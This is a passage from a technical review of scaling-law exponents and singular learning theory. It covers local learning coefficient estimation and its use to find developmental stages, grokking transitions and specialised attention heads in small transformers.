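| Text generated from the frequencies of token pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
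| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The exponents depend on the data, since the parameter exponent halves between the top of the table and the bottom. They also depend on the learner. A learner that counted the transitions in a random walk would have a data exponent of 1, so the transformer's 0.75 can't come from the data alone.

With standard parameterization, the exponents on real web text were 0.35 for parameters and 0.51 for data. The scaling rules may therefore affect the exponents, but those runs also used larger batches and contexts twice as long, and Barkeshli and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

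### A universal exponent of one-third

*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives an exponent that hardly depends on the data. A language model produces a score, or logit, for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. When one token is much more likely than the rest, the model has to learn large differences between logits.

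Let $b$ be the overall size of the logits, and suppose that the model already ranks the tokens correctly. The remaining loss then comes mostly from cases in which the two highest logits are nearly tied. The share of such cases falls as $1/b$, so the reducible loss does too, and its slope falls as $1/b^2$. Gradient descent moves $b$ at a rate proportional to this slope:

$$\frac{db}{d\tau}\propto\frac{1}{b^2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad b\propto\tau^{1/3}\quad\Rightarrow\quad L-E\propto\tau^{-1/3}$$

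Here $\tau$ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates of all steps so far. When the batch size and learning rate are fixed and the model uses each token once, $\tau$ is proportional to the amount of data. The result holds only while $b$ is large but still well below its final value.

Liu and colleagues found the predicted exponent in one-layer networks and in a small classifier trained on MNIST. They then evaluated saved checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, and fitted an exponent, a coefficient and a constant to the later part of each model's loss curve. The exponents were very close to 1/3. The curves for different model sizes also coincided once the researchers subtracted the constants. OLMo models gave similar results.

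The exponent is a real prediction, but the Pythia runs don't fully support the mechanism. The logits grew at about the predicted rate at first and then stopped, while the loss kept falling with the same exponent. Liu and colleagues attribute the later drop in loss to changes in the direction of the weights, which their solvable model does not cover. The derivation also assumes that training follows the gradient, and they leave open why this should describe Adam.

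### Whether later work settles the question

Cagnetta and colleagues predict different exponents for different texts, in models limited only by the amount of data. Liu and colleagues study how loss falls during a single pass through plentiful data, and they predict an exponent of 1/3 for almost any text. The two theories could both be right despite their apparent conflict, because they cover different regimes. A direct comparison would require training the same models on several corpora in both regimes and subtracting the irreducible loss each time.

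In April 2026, Simon and colleagues judged that no framework could yet do this robustly. They already knew of both theories, and cited the work of Cagnetta and colleagues as recent progress and that of Liu and Barkeshli as reason to think that the architecture and optimizer may matter. They also noted that the observed exponents don't look like simple fractions.

In June, Liu and Gore (2026) took the opposite view in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They argue that generic mechanisms set the exponents of current language models to one-third for training time and one for both width and depth. They say the data and the details of the architecture mainly affect the coefficients, and that researchers should concentrate on those.

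Other results from the same year make fixed exponents harder to defend. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) measured the parameter exponent in random-features regression with a data spectrum like that of natural language. It was about 0.12 with gradient descent and 0.31 with natural gradient descent, which rescales each step using the curvature of the model's outputs. Ten times as many parameters would cut the reducible loss by 24% with the smaller exponent and 51% with the larger. It is unknown whether this difference carries over to large language models.

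In September, *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) tested the one-third law with different optimizers. With SGD, the loss followed a single power of training time with an exponent close to 1/3. With Adam, no single exponent described the loss curves, but the best loss for a given amount of data still scaled with an exponent of 1/3. These results support a universal data exponent but weaken the original explanation, which derived it from the shape of the training curve.

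Simon and colleagues' judgement therefore still holds. Cagnetta and colleagues have come closest to deriving an exponent from measured properties of real text, but only for two small datasets and short contexts. The one-third law covers larger models, but its derivation does not describe how Adam trains them.

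## What singular learning theory predicts and how its central quantity is measured

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed in the 2000s, also centres on an exponent. This exponent describes how fast the set of parameters with loss below a threshold shrinks as the threshold is lowered. The theory uses the exponent and the loss to predict when a learner will switch from one kind of solution to another. It describes Bayesian learners, which use a probability distribution over all parameters, so applying it to gradient descent requires a further assumption.

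### Singular models and the local learning coefficient

A statistical model is regular if different parameters always give different predictions and every small change in the parameters changes the predictions to first order. A straight-line fit is regular. All other models are singular, including neural networks. In a network with rectified linear units, for instance, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving the weights coming out leaves every output unchanged. Near a minimum, a singular model's loss can be completely flat in some directions and rise more slowly than a parabola in others.

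To measure this, take a minimum $w^*$ and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. If the loss is $w^2$, these parameters form an interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$. If it is $w^4$, the length is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$. Making the tolerance 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first interval by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of only 10. Watanabe proved that for small $\epsilon$ the volume generally follows

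$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log\epsilon)^{m-1}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a positive integer, equal to 1 in the simplest cases. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, call the exponent $\lambda$ at a given minimum the local learning coefficient (LLC). It is 1/2 for $w^2$ and 1/4 for $w^4$. With two weights, it is 1 for the loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$ and 1/4 for $w_1^2w_2^4$. In a regular model with $d$ parameters, it is always $d/2$.

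The LLC is also roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify a good parameter when the tolerance is halved. Unlike sharpness, it does not change under a smooth, invertible change of variables, such as rescaling two adjacent layers.

### Why a Bayesian learner should jump

After seeing $n$ examples (not a width here), a Bayesian learner gives each parameter a weight proportional to $e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)$. Here $L_n$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the examples, and the prior $\varphi$ describes what the learner assumed beforehand. The free energy of a region of parameter space is minus the logarithm of its total weight:

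$$F_n=-\log\int e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw$$

The region with the lowest free energy holds the most probability.

A rough argument gives the size of the integral. Parameters whose loss exceeds the region's minimum $L$ by much more than $1/n$ contribute almost nothing. The rest fill a volume of about $n^{-\lambda}$, so the total weight is about $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$ and

$$F_n\approx nL+\lambda\log n$$

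Watanabe proved this formula for singular models, with a correction of $-(m-1)\log\log n$ and a remainder that stays bounded as $n$ grows. When $\lambda=d/2$, the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, a standard criterion for choosing between regular models.

Suppose now that region B has a lower loss than region A but a higher LLC. With few examples the $\log n$ term dominates, and the learner prefers A. The loss term grows faster, so B eventually wins. Leaving out the constants, the two free energies cross where

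$$\frac{n}{\log n}=\frac{\lambda_B-\lambda_A}{L_A-L_B}$$

The theory therefore predicts that the jump lowers the loss and raises the LLC, and it predicts the number of examples at which the jump happens.

### From a pentagon to a hexagon

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a tiny network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and reconstructs them. Researchers at Anthropic had introduced the model in 2022 to study how networks store more features than they have dimensions. Only one input is nonzero at a time, and the network assigns each input an arrow in the plane. In many solutions, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. The network represents all six inputs when the polygon is a hexagon, but ignores one when it is a pentagon.

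The LLC of each of these two solutions is half the number of independent parameter directions that change the loss. The network has 12 weights and 6 biases, which give 18 directions in total. Rotating the whole figure never changes the loss, so the hexagon has 17 directions that do and an LLC of 8.5. At the pentagon, the unused arrow's two weights and its bias can also vary without changing the loss, which leaves 14 directions and an LLC of 7.

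| Solution | LLC | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The right side of the crossing formula is $1.5/0.02055\approx73$, which gives $n\approx445$. Chen and colleagues also included a constant from the prior, which assigns higher probability to small weights. The hexagon has larger weights than the pentagon, so this constant adds 2.75 to its free energy relative to the pentagon's and moves the predicted crossing to 601.

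Chen and colleagues tested this prediction by drawing parameters from the Bayesian posterior with a standard Monte Carlo sampler, using ten datasets at each sample size, and sorting the draws by shape. Hexagons became more common than pentagons between 600 and 700 examples.

The match is uncertain because the losses in the table may be twice the values the free energy formula requires. The formula uses the negative log-likelihood per example. Chen and colleagues define the likelihood as proportional to $e^{-\|x-f(x)\|^2/2}$, so the negative log-likelihood is half the squared error plus a constant, but the table gives the full squared error. Halving each loss moves the crossing to about 1,010 examples, or 1,317 with the prior term. The agreement stands if the sampler used the full squared error, but if it used the likelihood as defined, the formula's prediction is too high by about a factor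 of two.

Constants that Chen and colleagues left out could also explain a gap of this size. To bring the crossing from 1,317 down to 650, these constants would have to favour the hexagon by about 5.8, roughly twice the prior term. Such constants matter a lot at a few hundred examples, where $\log n$ is only about 6. The experiment confirms that the learner jumps, and in which direction, but the closeness of 601 to the measured range is weak evidence. The experiment also did not test unusual exponents such as 1/4, because counting directions was enough to get both LLCs.

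Chen and colleagues also trained the network with SGD, starting near a four-cornered solution. In the runs with transitions, the loss fell in steps, and the estimated LLC rose at each step. They conjecture that every such jump in training has a Bayesian counterpart, a jump between the same two solutions. The reverse does not hold, since they never saw SGD make the Bayesian jump from the pentagon to the hexagon. Their calculation could not establish whether two of the jumps they saw in training have Bayesian counterparts. Researchers have since looked for similar steps in transformers, where they have to rely on estimates because nobody knows the exact LLCs.

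### Estimating the LLC by sampling

The volume law suggests a way to measure $\lambda$. Suppose one draws parameters near $w^*$ with probability proportional to $e^{-s\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the excess loss. If the volume within $\epsilon$ grows as $\epsilon^\lambda$, the average excess loss is

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty \epsilon\cdot\epsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-s\epsilon}\,d\epsilon}{\int_0^\infty \epsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-s\epsilon}\,d\epsilon}=\frac{\lambda}{s}$$

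Multiplying the measured average by $s$ therefore gives $\lambda$. Lau and colleagues set $s=n\beta$ with $\beta=1/\log n$, following a theorem of Watanabe's, and obtain the estimator

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\right)$$

With 100,000 examples, $n\beta$ is about 8,700. If the sampled parameters have an average loss 0.01 above that of $w^*$, the estimate is 87.

Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles SGD with added noise:

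$$\Delta w=\frac{\epsilon}{2}\left[-n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w)+\gamma(w^*-w)\right]+\text{noise of variance }\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the step size, $L_B$ is the loss on a small batch, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the pull that keeps the samples near $w^*$. Each step takes about as much compute as a step of SGD, so the method works on large networks.

### Checks against known answers

Deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, provide the best ground truth for checking LLC estimates. Such a network multiplies its input by a single matrix, the product of its layers' weight matrices. Many choices of weights give the same product, so the loss surface is singular. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the smallest LLC among the best solutions of any such network.

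Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, first used this formula to test the estimator on large models. They acknowledged that earlier evidence had not shown it was accurate for large networks, because the true value was known only for models with two parameters. The final version of their experiment covered about 550 random networks with roughly 1,000 to 100 million parameters. The estimates closely matched the formula at all these sizes, whether they started from an exact solution or from one found by SGD. However, they tuned the sampler separately for each range of sizes.

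A second check compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which uses all the data at every step and rejects some steps to correct numerical errors. On a network with two hidden layers of 20 rectified linear units, the two samplers gave matching estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. SGLD's use of small batches therefore had little effect on the estimates, at least in a network this small.

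SGLD did less well in a later benchmark. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that Aoyagi's formula gives only a lower bound on the LLC at a randomly chosen solution, so they constructed solutions whose exact LLCs they could calculate and tested five samplers on them. Plain SGLD had almost no average error at some step sizes, but many of its runs diverged at those step sizes. It also consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate solutions. A version that rescales each step as RMSProp does was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked solutions more reliably, though it overestimated the LLC at less degenerate ones.

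No theorem guarantees that these samplers converge. The existing proofs require a limit on how fast the gradient can grow, and Hitchcock and Hoogland showed that linear networks with more than one layer violate this requirement.

In practice, the step size matters most. If it is too small, the sampler doesn't explore far enough and the estimate comes out too low, while too large a step size makes the estimate too high or causes the run to diverge. Lau and colleagues recommend adjusting the step size until the Metropolis acceptance test would accept 90% to 95% of the steps. The estimate can also be negative, which is impossible for a true LLC, if the sampler moves to parameters with a lower loss than $w^*$. Chen and colleagues got negative values at their most degenerate solutions. A stronger pull towards $w^*$ can prevent this, but if the pull is too strong, the estimate mostly reflects the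 pull instead of the shape of the loss surface. On a small transformer, Hitchcock and Hoogland found that SGLD with a badly chosen step size could return plausible but wrong values without any obvious warning sign.

For ordinary trained networks, no true value is available for comparison. Lau and colleagues estimated an LLC of about 1,000 for an MNIST classifier with 1.9 million parameters, whereas a regular model of that size would have an LLC of about 930,000. In their ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy. They trusted comparisons between similar runs more than the absolute values.

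### Whether the theory explains generalization

Watanabe also proved that the expected test loss of a Bayesian learner exceeds the lowest achievable loss by about $\lambda/n$. In 2023, Joar Skalse disputed some enthusiasts' conclusion that singular learning theory explains why neural networks generalize. The LLC measures how hard it is for a particular model to identify a function, which need not match how simple the function is in any ordinary sense. Inferring that networks favour simple functions also requires facts about which parameters produce which functions, and the theory doesn't provide them.

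Lau and colleagues accept the distinction and give an extreme example with one parameter between 0 and 1:

$$f(x,w)=w^8f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x)$$

Let $f_1$ be the identity function and $f_2$ a random lookup table. The lookup table is more complicated but has the lower LLC, 1/16 compared with 1/2 for the identity. If the mean squared difference between the two functions is 1, about 56% of all values of $w$ come within 0.0001 of the lookup table in squared error, while only about 0.1% come that close to the identity. A Bayesian learner with this model would therefore find the lookup table much easier to learn. Lau and colleagues call the example contrived and suspect that the LLC may be closer to a general measure of complexity in real networks, but they leave this open.

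Daniel Murfet, a coauthor of both the LLC paper and the polygon experiments, answered Skalse by separating two puzzles. The first is how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalize at all. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to solving this, apart from questions such as whether the infinite-data limit applies and how SGD relates to Bayesian learning. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize well on natural data. Murfet agreed that the theory is far from solving this, though it reduces the problem to explaining why networks on such data have a low loss, a low LLC and a low singular fluctuation (a second constant). Murfet also conceded that some popular accounts had misled readers, and thought the theory was most promising as a way to explain sudden changes during training.

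Skalse accepted that this reduction is useful and also expects low LLCs to go with simplicity in real networks. Little disagreement remained about the mathematics. Skalse was right on the narrower point that a formula containing $\lambda$ can't explain good generalization until someone explains why $\lambda$ is small.

### Whether the estimates measure singularities at all

Vaintrob (2025), in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, raises a more basic problem. Vaintrob accepts that the free energy formula becomes exact for any fixed network with enough data, but a network with many parameters could, in the worst case, need a number of examples exponential in some power of the parameter count. The formula also requires an exact singularity, which almost any small disturbance of the loss surface removes.

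For example, the one-parameter loss $w^4+0.01w^2$ has a true LLC of 1/2, because the quadratic term dominates very close to the minimum. The estimator would give about 0.27 with 650 examples and about 0.49 with 17 million. With the smaller dataset, it measures the quartic shape farther from the minimum, which is a real property of the loss surface but doesn't affect the limit $\epsilon\to0$ that defines the LLC.

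Something similar probably happened in an experiment in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025). Polynomial regression is a regular model, so the LLC should be about half the degree, but the estimates were lower, and lowest when the inputs came from the narrowest interval. On inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, high powers are almost zero, so changing their coefficients hardly affects the loss and the sampler treats these directions as flat. At degrees above 500, the 500 training examples also leave some directions exactly flat in the training loss. Lakkapragada suggests instead that restricting the inputs creates singularities, but it can't, because two polynomials that agree on an interval are identical.

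Worst-case arguments often turn out not to matter in practice, as Vaintrob acknowledges, so the case rests on two examples in which the theory's predictions fail "already to first order":

- **Modular addition.** The network learns to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number. A mean-field calculation, which experiments confirmed, found that each hidden unit's weights behave roughly like an independent draw from a fixed distribution. The leading part of the free energy is then a contribution per unit that depends on this whole distribution. No single singularity controls it, and the resulting coefficient isn't even a rational number, as a true LLC must be.
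- **Low-rank factorization.** Two thin matrices multiply to approximate a trained weight matrix. Singular learning theory gives a clean answer if some singular values of the target are exactly zero and the others are well above zero. In trained networks, most singular values instead fall off roughly as $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.3 and 0.5. At $\alpha=0.4$, the 501st value is only 0.08% smaller than the 500th, so there is no natural place to cut. According to Vaintrob, treating the small values as zero gives the wrong growth of the free energy with $n$, even as a power law.

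The second example also limits what the successful checks can show. The deep linear networks had targets with an exact solution, and many of the targets had exactly reduced rank. Another of Lakkapragada's experiments likewise factorized 100-by-100 matrices of exact rank $r$. Theory predicts an LLC of $100r-0.5r^2$, and the fitted curve had the terms $87.3r-0.429r^2$, which is fairly close. These tests show that the estimator can recover an LLC where the singularity is exact, but not that networks trained on real data have such singularities. But Vaintrob only sketches the factorization argument and promises the detailed mathematics later, so it is harder to assess than the modular addition result.

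*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) may partly answer this. It proves that, under certain conditions, SGLD takes nearly the same path on the data distribution as on a truncated version that leaves out fine details. An estimate from real data could then reflect an exact singularity of a simpler problem. This would help where the details separate cleanly from the rest, but they don't separate cleanly in Vaintrob's factorization example.

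The dispute affects how to describe the existing experiments. Timaeus, a research organization that applies singular learning theory to AI safety, wrote that its papers "verify key predictions" of the theory. Vaintrob admires much of this work but regards it as thermodynamics. On this view, $\hat\lambda$ is a heat capacity, which measures how much the loss rises when one adds noise at a given temperature, and it can be informative whether or not it reflects a singularity. Furman and Lau also describe the learning coefficient as a specific heat, though in the low-temperature limit.

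Varying $n\beta$, the inverse temperature, is one way to tell the two readings apart. Near an exact singularity, the estimate should level off as $n\beta$ grows, but Vaintrob reports that it doesn't in the cases of interest. Researchers often don't use the value of $n\beta$ that the theory prescribes. For example, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses $n\beta=30$, chosen after trying a range of values. At that setting, an estimate of 60 would mean that the sampled networks' loss was on average 2 higher than the trained network's, which is far from the limit where this difference goes to zero.

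## Developmental stages in transformers found with the local learning coefficient

Whatever the LLC estimates measure, researchers can compute them throughout a training run and check whether they change when the network does. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for two small transformers in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters, trained for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. It had two layers of eight attention heads each, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, but none of the fully connected blocks that transformers normally also contain. Their absence makes it easier to work out what each head does. The other transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to solve small regression problems.

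### Where the boundaries go

Hoogland and colleagues expected the LLC of a network in training to plateau briefly between periods of change, by analogy with the jumps of a Bayesian learner. They smoothed the curve of LLC estimates, calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time, and placed a boundary wherever the slope was zero or close to it. A developmental stage is the stretch of training between two of these plateaus.

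Once the settings are fixed, this procedure needs no human judgement. But the boundaries depend on the spacing of the saved checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the threshold for "close enough", and whether one uses training time or its logarithm.

The LLC is defined only at a local minimum of the loss, and a network is usually not at one during training. A strong pull towards the current weights still kept the estimates stable, and nobody has fully explained why. For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues set $n\beta$ to about 22, based on a batch of 100 examples, whereas the theory's formula would give about 72,000 for a million examples. The estimates therefore describe the loss surface fairly far from the trained weights.

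### Five stages in the language model

| Steps | What changed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It began to use token positions and learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads started to form |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model made better use of earlier text |
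| 17,000 to 50,000 | Nothing significant found |

To test the first change, Hoogland and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the frequencies of bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens) in the training data. The match was best around step 900, when the model's loss on this test was only 0.3 above the lowest possible value. Setting the model's information about token positions to zero made almost no difference to the test loss before step 900, but increased it afterwards. During the second stage, the model also improved more on common three- and four-token sequences than on other text.

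The next two stages involve the induction circuit, which Olsson and colleagues had described in 2022. This circuit continues repeated sequences. A previous-token head in the first layer gives each position information about the token before it. An induction head in the second layer uses this information to find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and predicts it again. For example, the model's tokenizer splits the name "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". When the name first appears, the preceding text gives little basis for predicting "urs" after "D", but at later mentions the model can copy the continuation.

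On random test sequences, two first-layer heads attended increasingly to the previous token from step 6,500 to step 17,000. Two second-layer heads began to look back to earlier occurrences of the current token after step 8,500. The loss on the 500th token of a text also fell relative to the loss on the 50th, as expected if the model was learning from context.

The stages cover the whole run, so every change falls somewhere within them, and only changes that start or end near a boundary support the division. The bigram score and the use of positions both changed direction near step 900, and the induction heads began to form near step 8,500. But the previous-token heads developed across two stages. The heads that later formed the circuit had also started to pass information to each other before step 6,500, though this did not yet measurably affect the model's outputs or attention patterns.

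Hoogland and colleagues repeated the run with four other random seeds. The first four stages appeared every time, but in three of the five runs the last stage split further. They drew no conclusions from the further splits because the estimates late in training are noisy.

### The regression model and the Hessian

The regression model was trained on sequences of input-output pairs, each sequence generated by one linear function plus noise. Its task was to predict each output from its input and the preceding pairs. By step 1,000, it had learned to predict roughly zero every time, which is the best guess without using the preceding pairs. From step 1,000 to 40,000, it learned to use those pairs.

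During the next two stages, which lasted until step 320,000, the estimated LLC fell substantially. The model kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. Many of the weights in its normalization layers went to zero, which stopped some of the weights in the next layer from affecting the output and may explain part of the fall in the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change after step 320,000. All five seeds produced the same five stages with little variation. The boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 were also clearly visible in the loss, so finding them didn't require the LLC.

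For this model only, Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC with the trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian. These statistics revealed one of the four boundaries. They rose with the LLC at first, but began to fall around step 20,000 while the LLC was still rising, and began to rise again around step 120,000 while the LLC was falling. The comparison shows that the LLC measures more than sharpness. The researchers explain that the sharpest directions dominate the Hessian statistics, whereas the LLC also depends on how flat the other directions are.

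### What the theory predicted

Singular learning theory gave Hoogland and colleagues a reason to look for plateaus, but it did not predict how many there would be, when they would occur or what the model would learn between them. In the polygon experiments, Chen and colleagues could calculate a crossing point because they knew the loss and LLC of both solutions. Nobody can list the solutions available to a language model, let alone their LLCs. Hoogland and colleagues therefore located the plateaus and then searched for changes that coincided with them. Some of their measurements came from the earlier work on induction heads, which gave them less freedom to choose measurements that fit the plateaus, but they still observed the match afterwards rather than predicting it.

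A one-layer language model shows that the connection can be loose. Its predictions matched the bigram frequencies best at step 900, as in the two-layer model. But step 900 was the second boundary in this model instead of the first, because the LLC estimate fell between steps 400 and 900, which added a stage. Hoogland and colleagues did not closely investigate why.

The falling LLCs are a more basic problem, because the standard Bayesian jump raises the LLC. The estimated LLC fell in one stage of the two-layer language model and two stages of the regression model. A lower LLC at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, but an ideal Bayesian learner would then have preferred the simpler solution from the start. Hoogland and colleagues call a full account of these stages an open problem. They also write that they have not established a causal link between the LLC and the changes inside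 the model, despite the word "drives" in their title.

### Measuring single attention heads

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) measured the LLC of individual heads in the same kind of language model. Their sampler changes only one head's weights. They can also calculate the loss on other data, such as code, to see how much the head contributes there.

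The heads' curves started out similar and then diverged. When a clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the heads' functions. Heads that memorize multigrams (common combinations of tokens that need not be adjacent) had different curves from previous-token heads, induction heads and heads that attend to the current token. In the second layer, heads with a higher LLC had generally memorized more multigrams, while heads that followed a simple rule, such as matching brackets, had a lower LLC.

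Wang and colleagues also predicted how heads' LLCs would change on code. Programs repeat variable names and syntax, so an induction head should have a higher LLC on code than on the general training text. A head that has memorized multigrams rare in code should have a lower one. Both predictions held. The measurements on code also separated two induction heads whose LLCs on general text were nearly identical. Wang and colleagues inferred that the head with the higher LLC on code specialized in patterns common in code. Consistent with this, switching that head off hurt predictions most in passages with punctuation and special characters.

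These predictions cover only direction, not size, but they follow from what the LLC is supposed to measure. A separate method confirmed the last one. The predictions rely only on the order of the LLC estimates, which Wang and colleagues trust more than the values.

Wang and colleagues also used the refined LLC to find a circuit that nobody had described before. Around step 6,500, the two-layer model starts to behave differently from a one-layer model, so they suspected that heads in different layers were beginning to work together. To isolate the simpler patterns, they measured each head's LLC on text generated by a one-layer model. From about step 6,500, the LLC fell in the first-layer multigram heads and rose in the second-layer heads. This was one clue that the two layers work together to predict more complex multigrams, and they then found further evidence with other interpretability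 techniques.

### A transformer that learns to sort

In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer transformer with two heads to sort ten different numbers between 0 and 50. The loss fell and the LLC rose while the model learned to sort. For a while, the two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. They then divided the numbers between them, and the LLC fell moderately. The same division appeared without weight decay, which researchers often credit with simplifying networks.

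The spacing of the numbers affected the final solution. When the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list was 2.2 instead of 4.7, the heads first split the numbers between them, but this split later disappeared. One head ended up copying every number while the other slightly counteracted it, and the LLC fell further.

Urdshals and Urdshals chose the boundaries between stages by eye, using several measures and plots of the heads' weights. They note that placing boundaries only at the peaks and troughs of such measures would have missed the stage with overlapping heads. The LLC also fell slightly in a model with a single head, where no division is possible, so the division can't account for all of the decrease.

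The free energy formula doesn't explain the timing here either. Both the loss and the LLC fell when the heads divided the numbers between them. If we ignore the formula's smaller terms, this solution has lower free energy for any number of examples, yet the model first spent time with overlapping heads.

### Generalizing first and memorizing later

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* used the theory to predict the order in which another regression transformer, with 2.65 million parameters, finds two solutions. The training sequences were like those in the earlier regression experiment, but the linear functions came from a fixed list. The model can memorize the list and work out which function generated a sequence, or it can use ridge regression, which also works for functions that are not on the list. Memorizing gives a lower loss on the training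 distribution, but this advantage shrinks as the list grows. A longer list should also raise the LLC of the memorizing solution, because there is more to store.

Suppose that memorizing has an LLC 50 higher than ridge regression and a loss 0.01 lower. By the crossing formula, a Bayesian learner would switch to memorizing after about 55,000 examples. If the loss were only 0.001 lower, it would switch after about 670,000. With a short list, the model should therefore memorize straight away. With a medium list, it should use ridge regression first and memorize later, and with a long list it should still be using ridge regression when training ends.

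The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. With up to 128 functions, the models ended up memorizing, and with 362 or more they ended up with ridge regression. Between 16 and 128 functions, the loss on new functions first fell towards the level of ridge regression and then rose again as the models specialized. Others had already reported this pattern, so the theory explained it after the fact, but the LLC measurements were a new test. The LLC of the memorizing models grew with the number of functions and crossed that of ridge regression at about the number where the pattern first appeared.

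Two results did not match expectations. The LLC of the memorizing models stopped growing once the list exceeded 32 functions, perhaps because the models had memorized the list incompletely. More importantly, models trained on long lists kept using ridge regression, although a Bayesian learner with enough data would eventually abandon it. The paper suggests several possible reasons, including limited capacity, too little training and a real difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent, but does not settle on one.

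### Predicting grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time and then suddenly improves. Researchers often study grokking by training networks on modular addition. The length of the delay would be a natural thing for a theory of sudden transitions to predict.

Lakkapragada tried to do this with a law modelled on the Arrhenius equation, which gives the rate of a chemical reaction. If $r$ is the number of steps between memorizing and generalizing, the proposed law is

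$$r\propto\exp\left[\beta_{\text{eff}}\,(F_{\text{before}}-F_{\text{after}})\right]$$

where $F$ is the free energy and $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ depends on settings such as the learning rate. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks to add numbers modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. Among these, the logarithm of the delay tended to fall as the free energy difference rose, though the fit was weak. Lakkapragada counts this as support for the law, but with a positive $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ the formula requires the delay to rise. A second test, with 60 runs of the superposition model from the polygon experiments, produced a rising line. A cruder way of detecting the transitions turned it into a falling one, and Lakkapragada judged that test inconclusive.

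The analogy is also incomplete. In chemistry, a reaction's rate depends on the height of the energy barrier between two states, which can be high even if the states have similar energies. Lakkapragada leaves estimating that barrier to future work.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derived formulas for the LLC itself. Their networks have one hidden layer of $K$ units that square their inputs, and they add numbers modulo $p$. Each hidden unit has $2p$ incoming and $p$ outgoing weights. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four changes nothing, so each unit has $3p-1$ independent directions that affect the output. In the typical case each direction contributes 1/2, and a network that generalizes should have

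$$\lambda=\frac{K(3p-1)}{2}$$

With $p=53$ and 1,024 hidden units, this gives 80,896. Cullen and colleagues tested whether the estimated LLC at the end of training grows linearly with $p$ and with $K$, and found that it did. But half the number of weights, $3pK/2$, also grows linearly with both and is 81,408 for this network, so the test can't distinguish the formula from a plain parameter count. Comparing absolute values might have distinguished the two, but Cullen and colleagues did not rely on absolute values because they depend on the sampler's settings.

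The formulas don't support the paper's account of grokking as a move from a higher LLC to a lower one. For a network that has only memorized, they give an LLC of at most $pK/2$, or 27,136 in this example, which is well below the value for a network that generalizes. This is probably because the memorizing formula treats the hidden weights as frozen and counts only the output weights, so the two values are for different models. A generalizing network that effectively uses only some of its hidden units would have a lower LLC, but the formulas don't predict how many it uses.

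The measurements fit the account better. Averaged over 100 runs, the estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new data improved, even though Cullen and colleagues calculated it from training data alone. The trace of the Hessian, a measure of curvature, followed nearly the same path until the transition ended, then rose while the LLC kept falling. Curvature was about as good a sign of grokking as the LLC, unlike in Hoogland and colleagues' regression model. Cullen and colleagues state that their theory addresses which solution a Bayesian learner prefers, and that the optimizer determines when a network reaches it.

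### Choosing data to steer the solution

A stronger test is to use the theory to change what a network learns. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) start from susceptibilities, which measure how a property of the model responds to a small change in the training data. Let $\mu$ be a list of such properties, for example one LLC-like quantity for each attention head, and let $h$ be the weights given to different training examples. For small changes,

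$$d\mu=\chi\,dh$$

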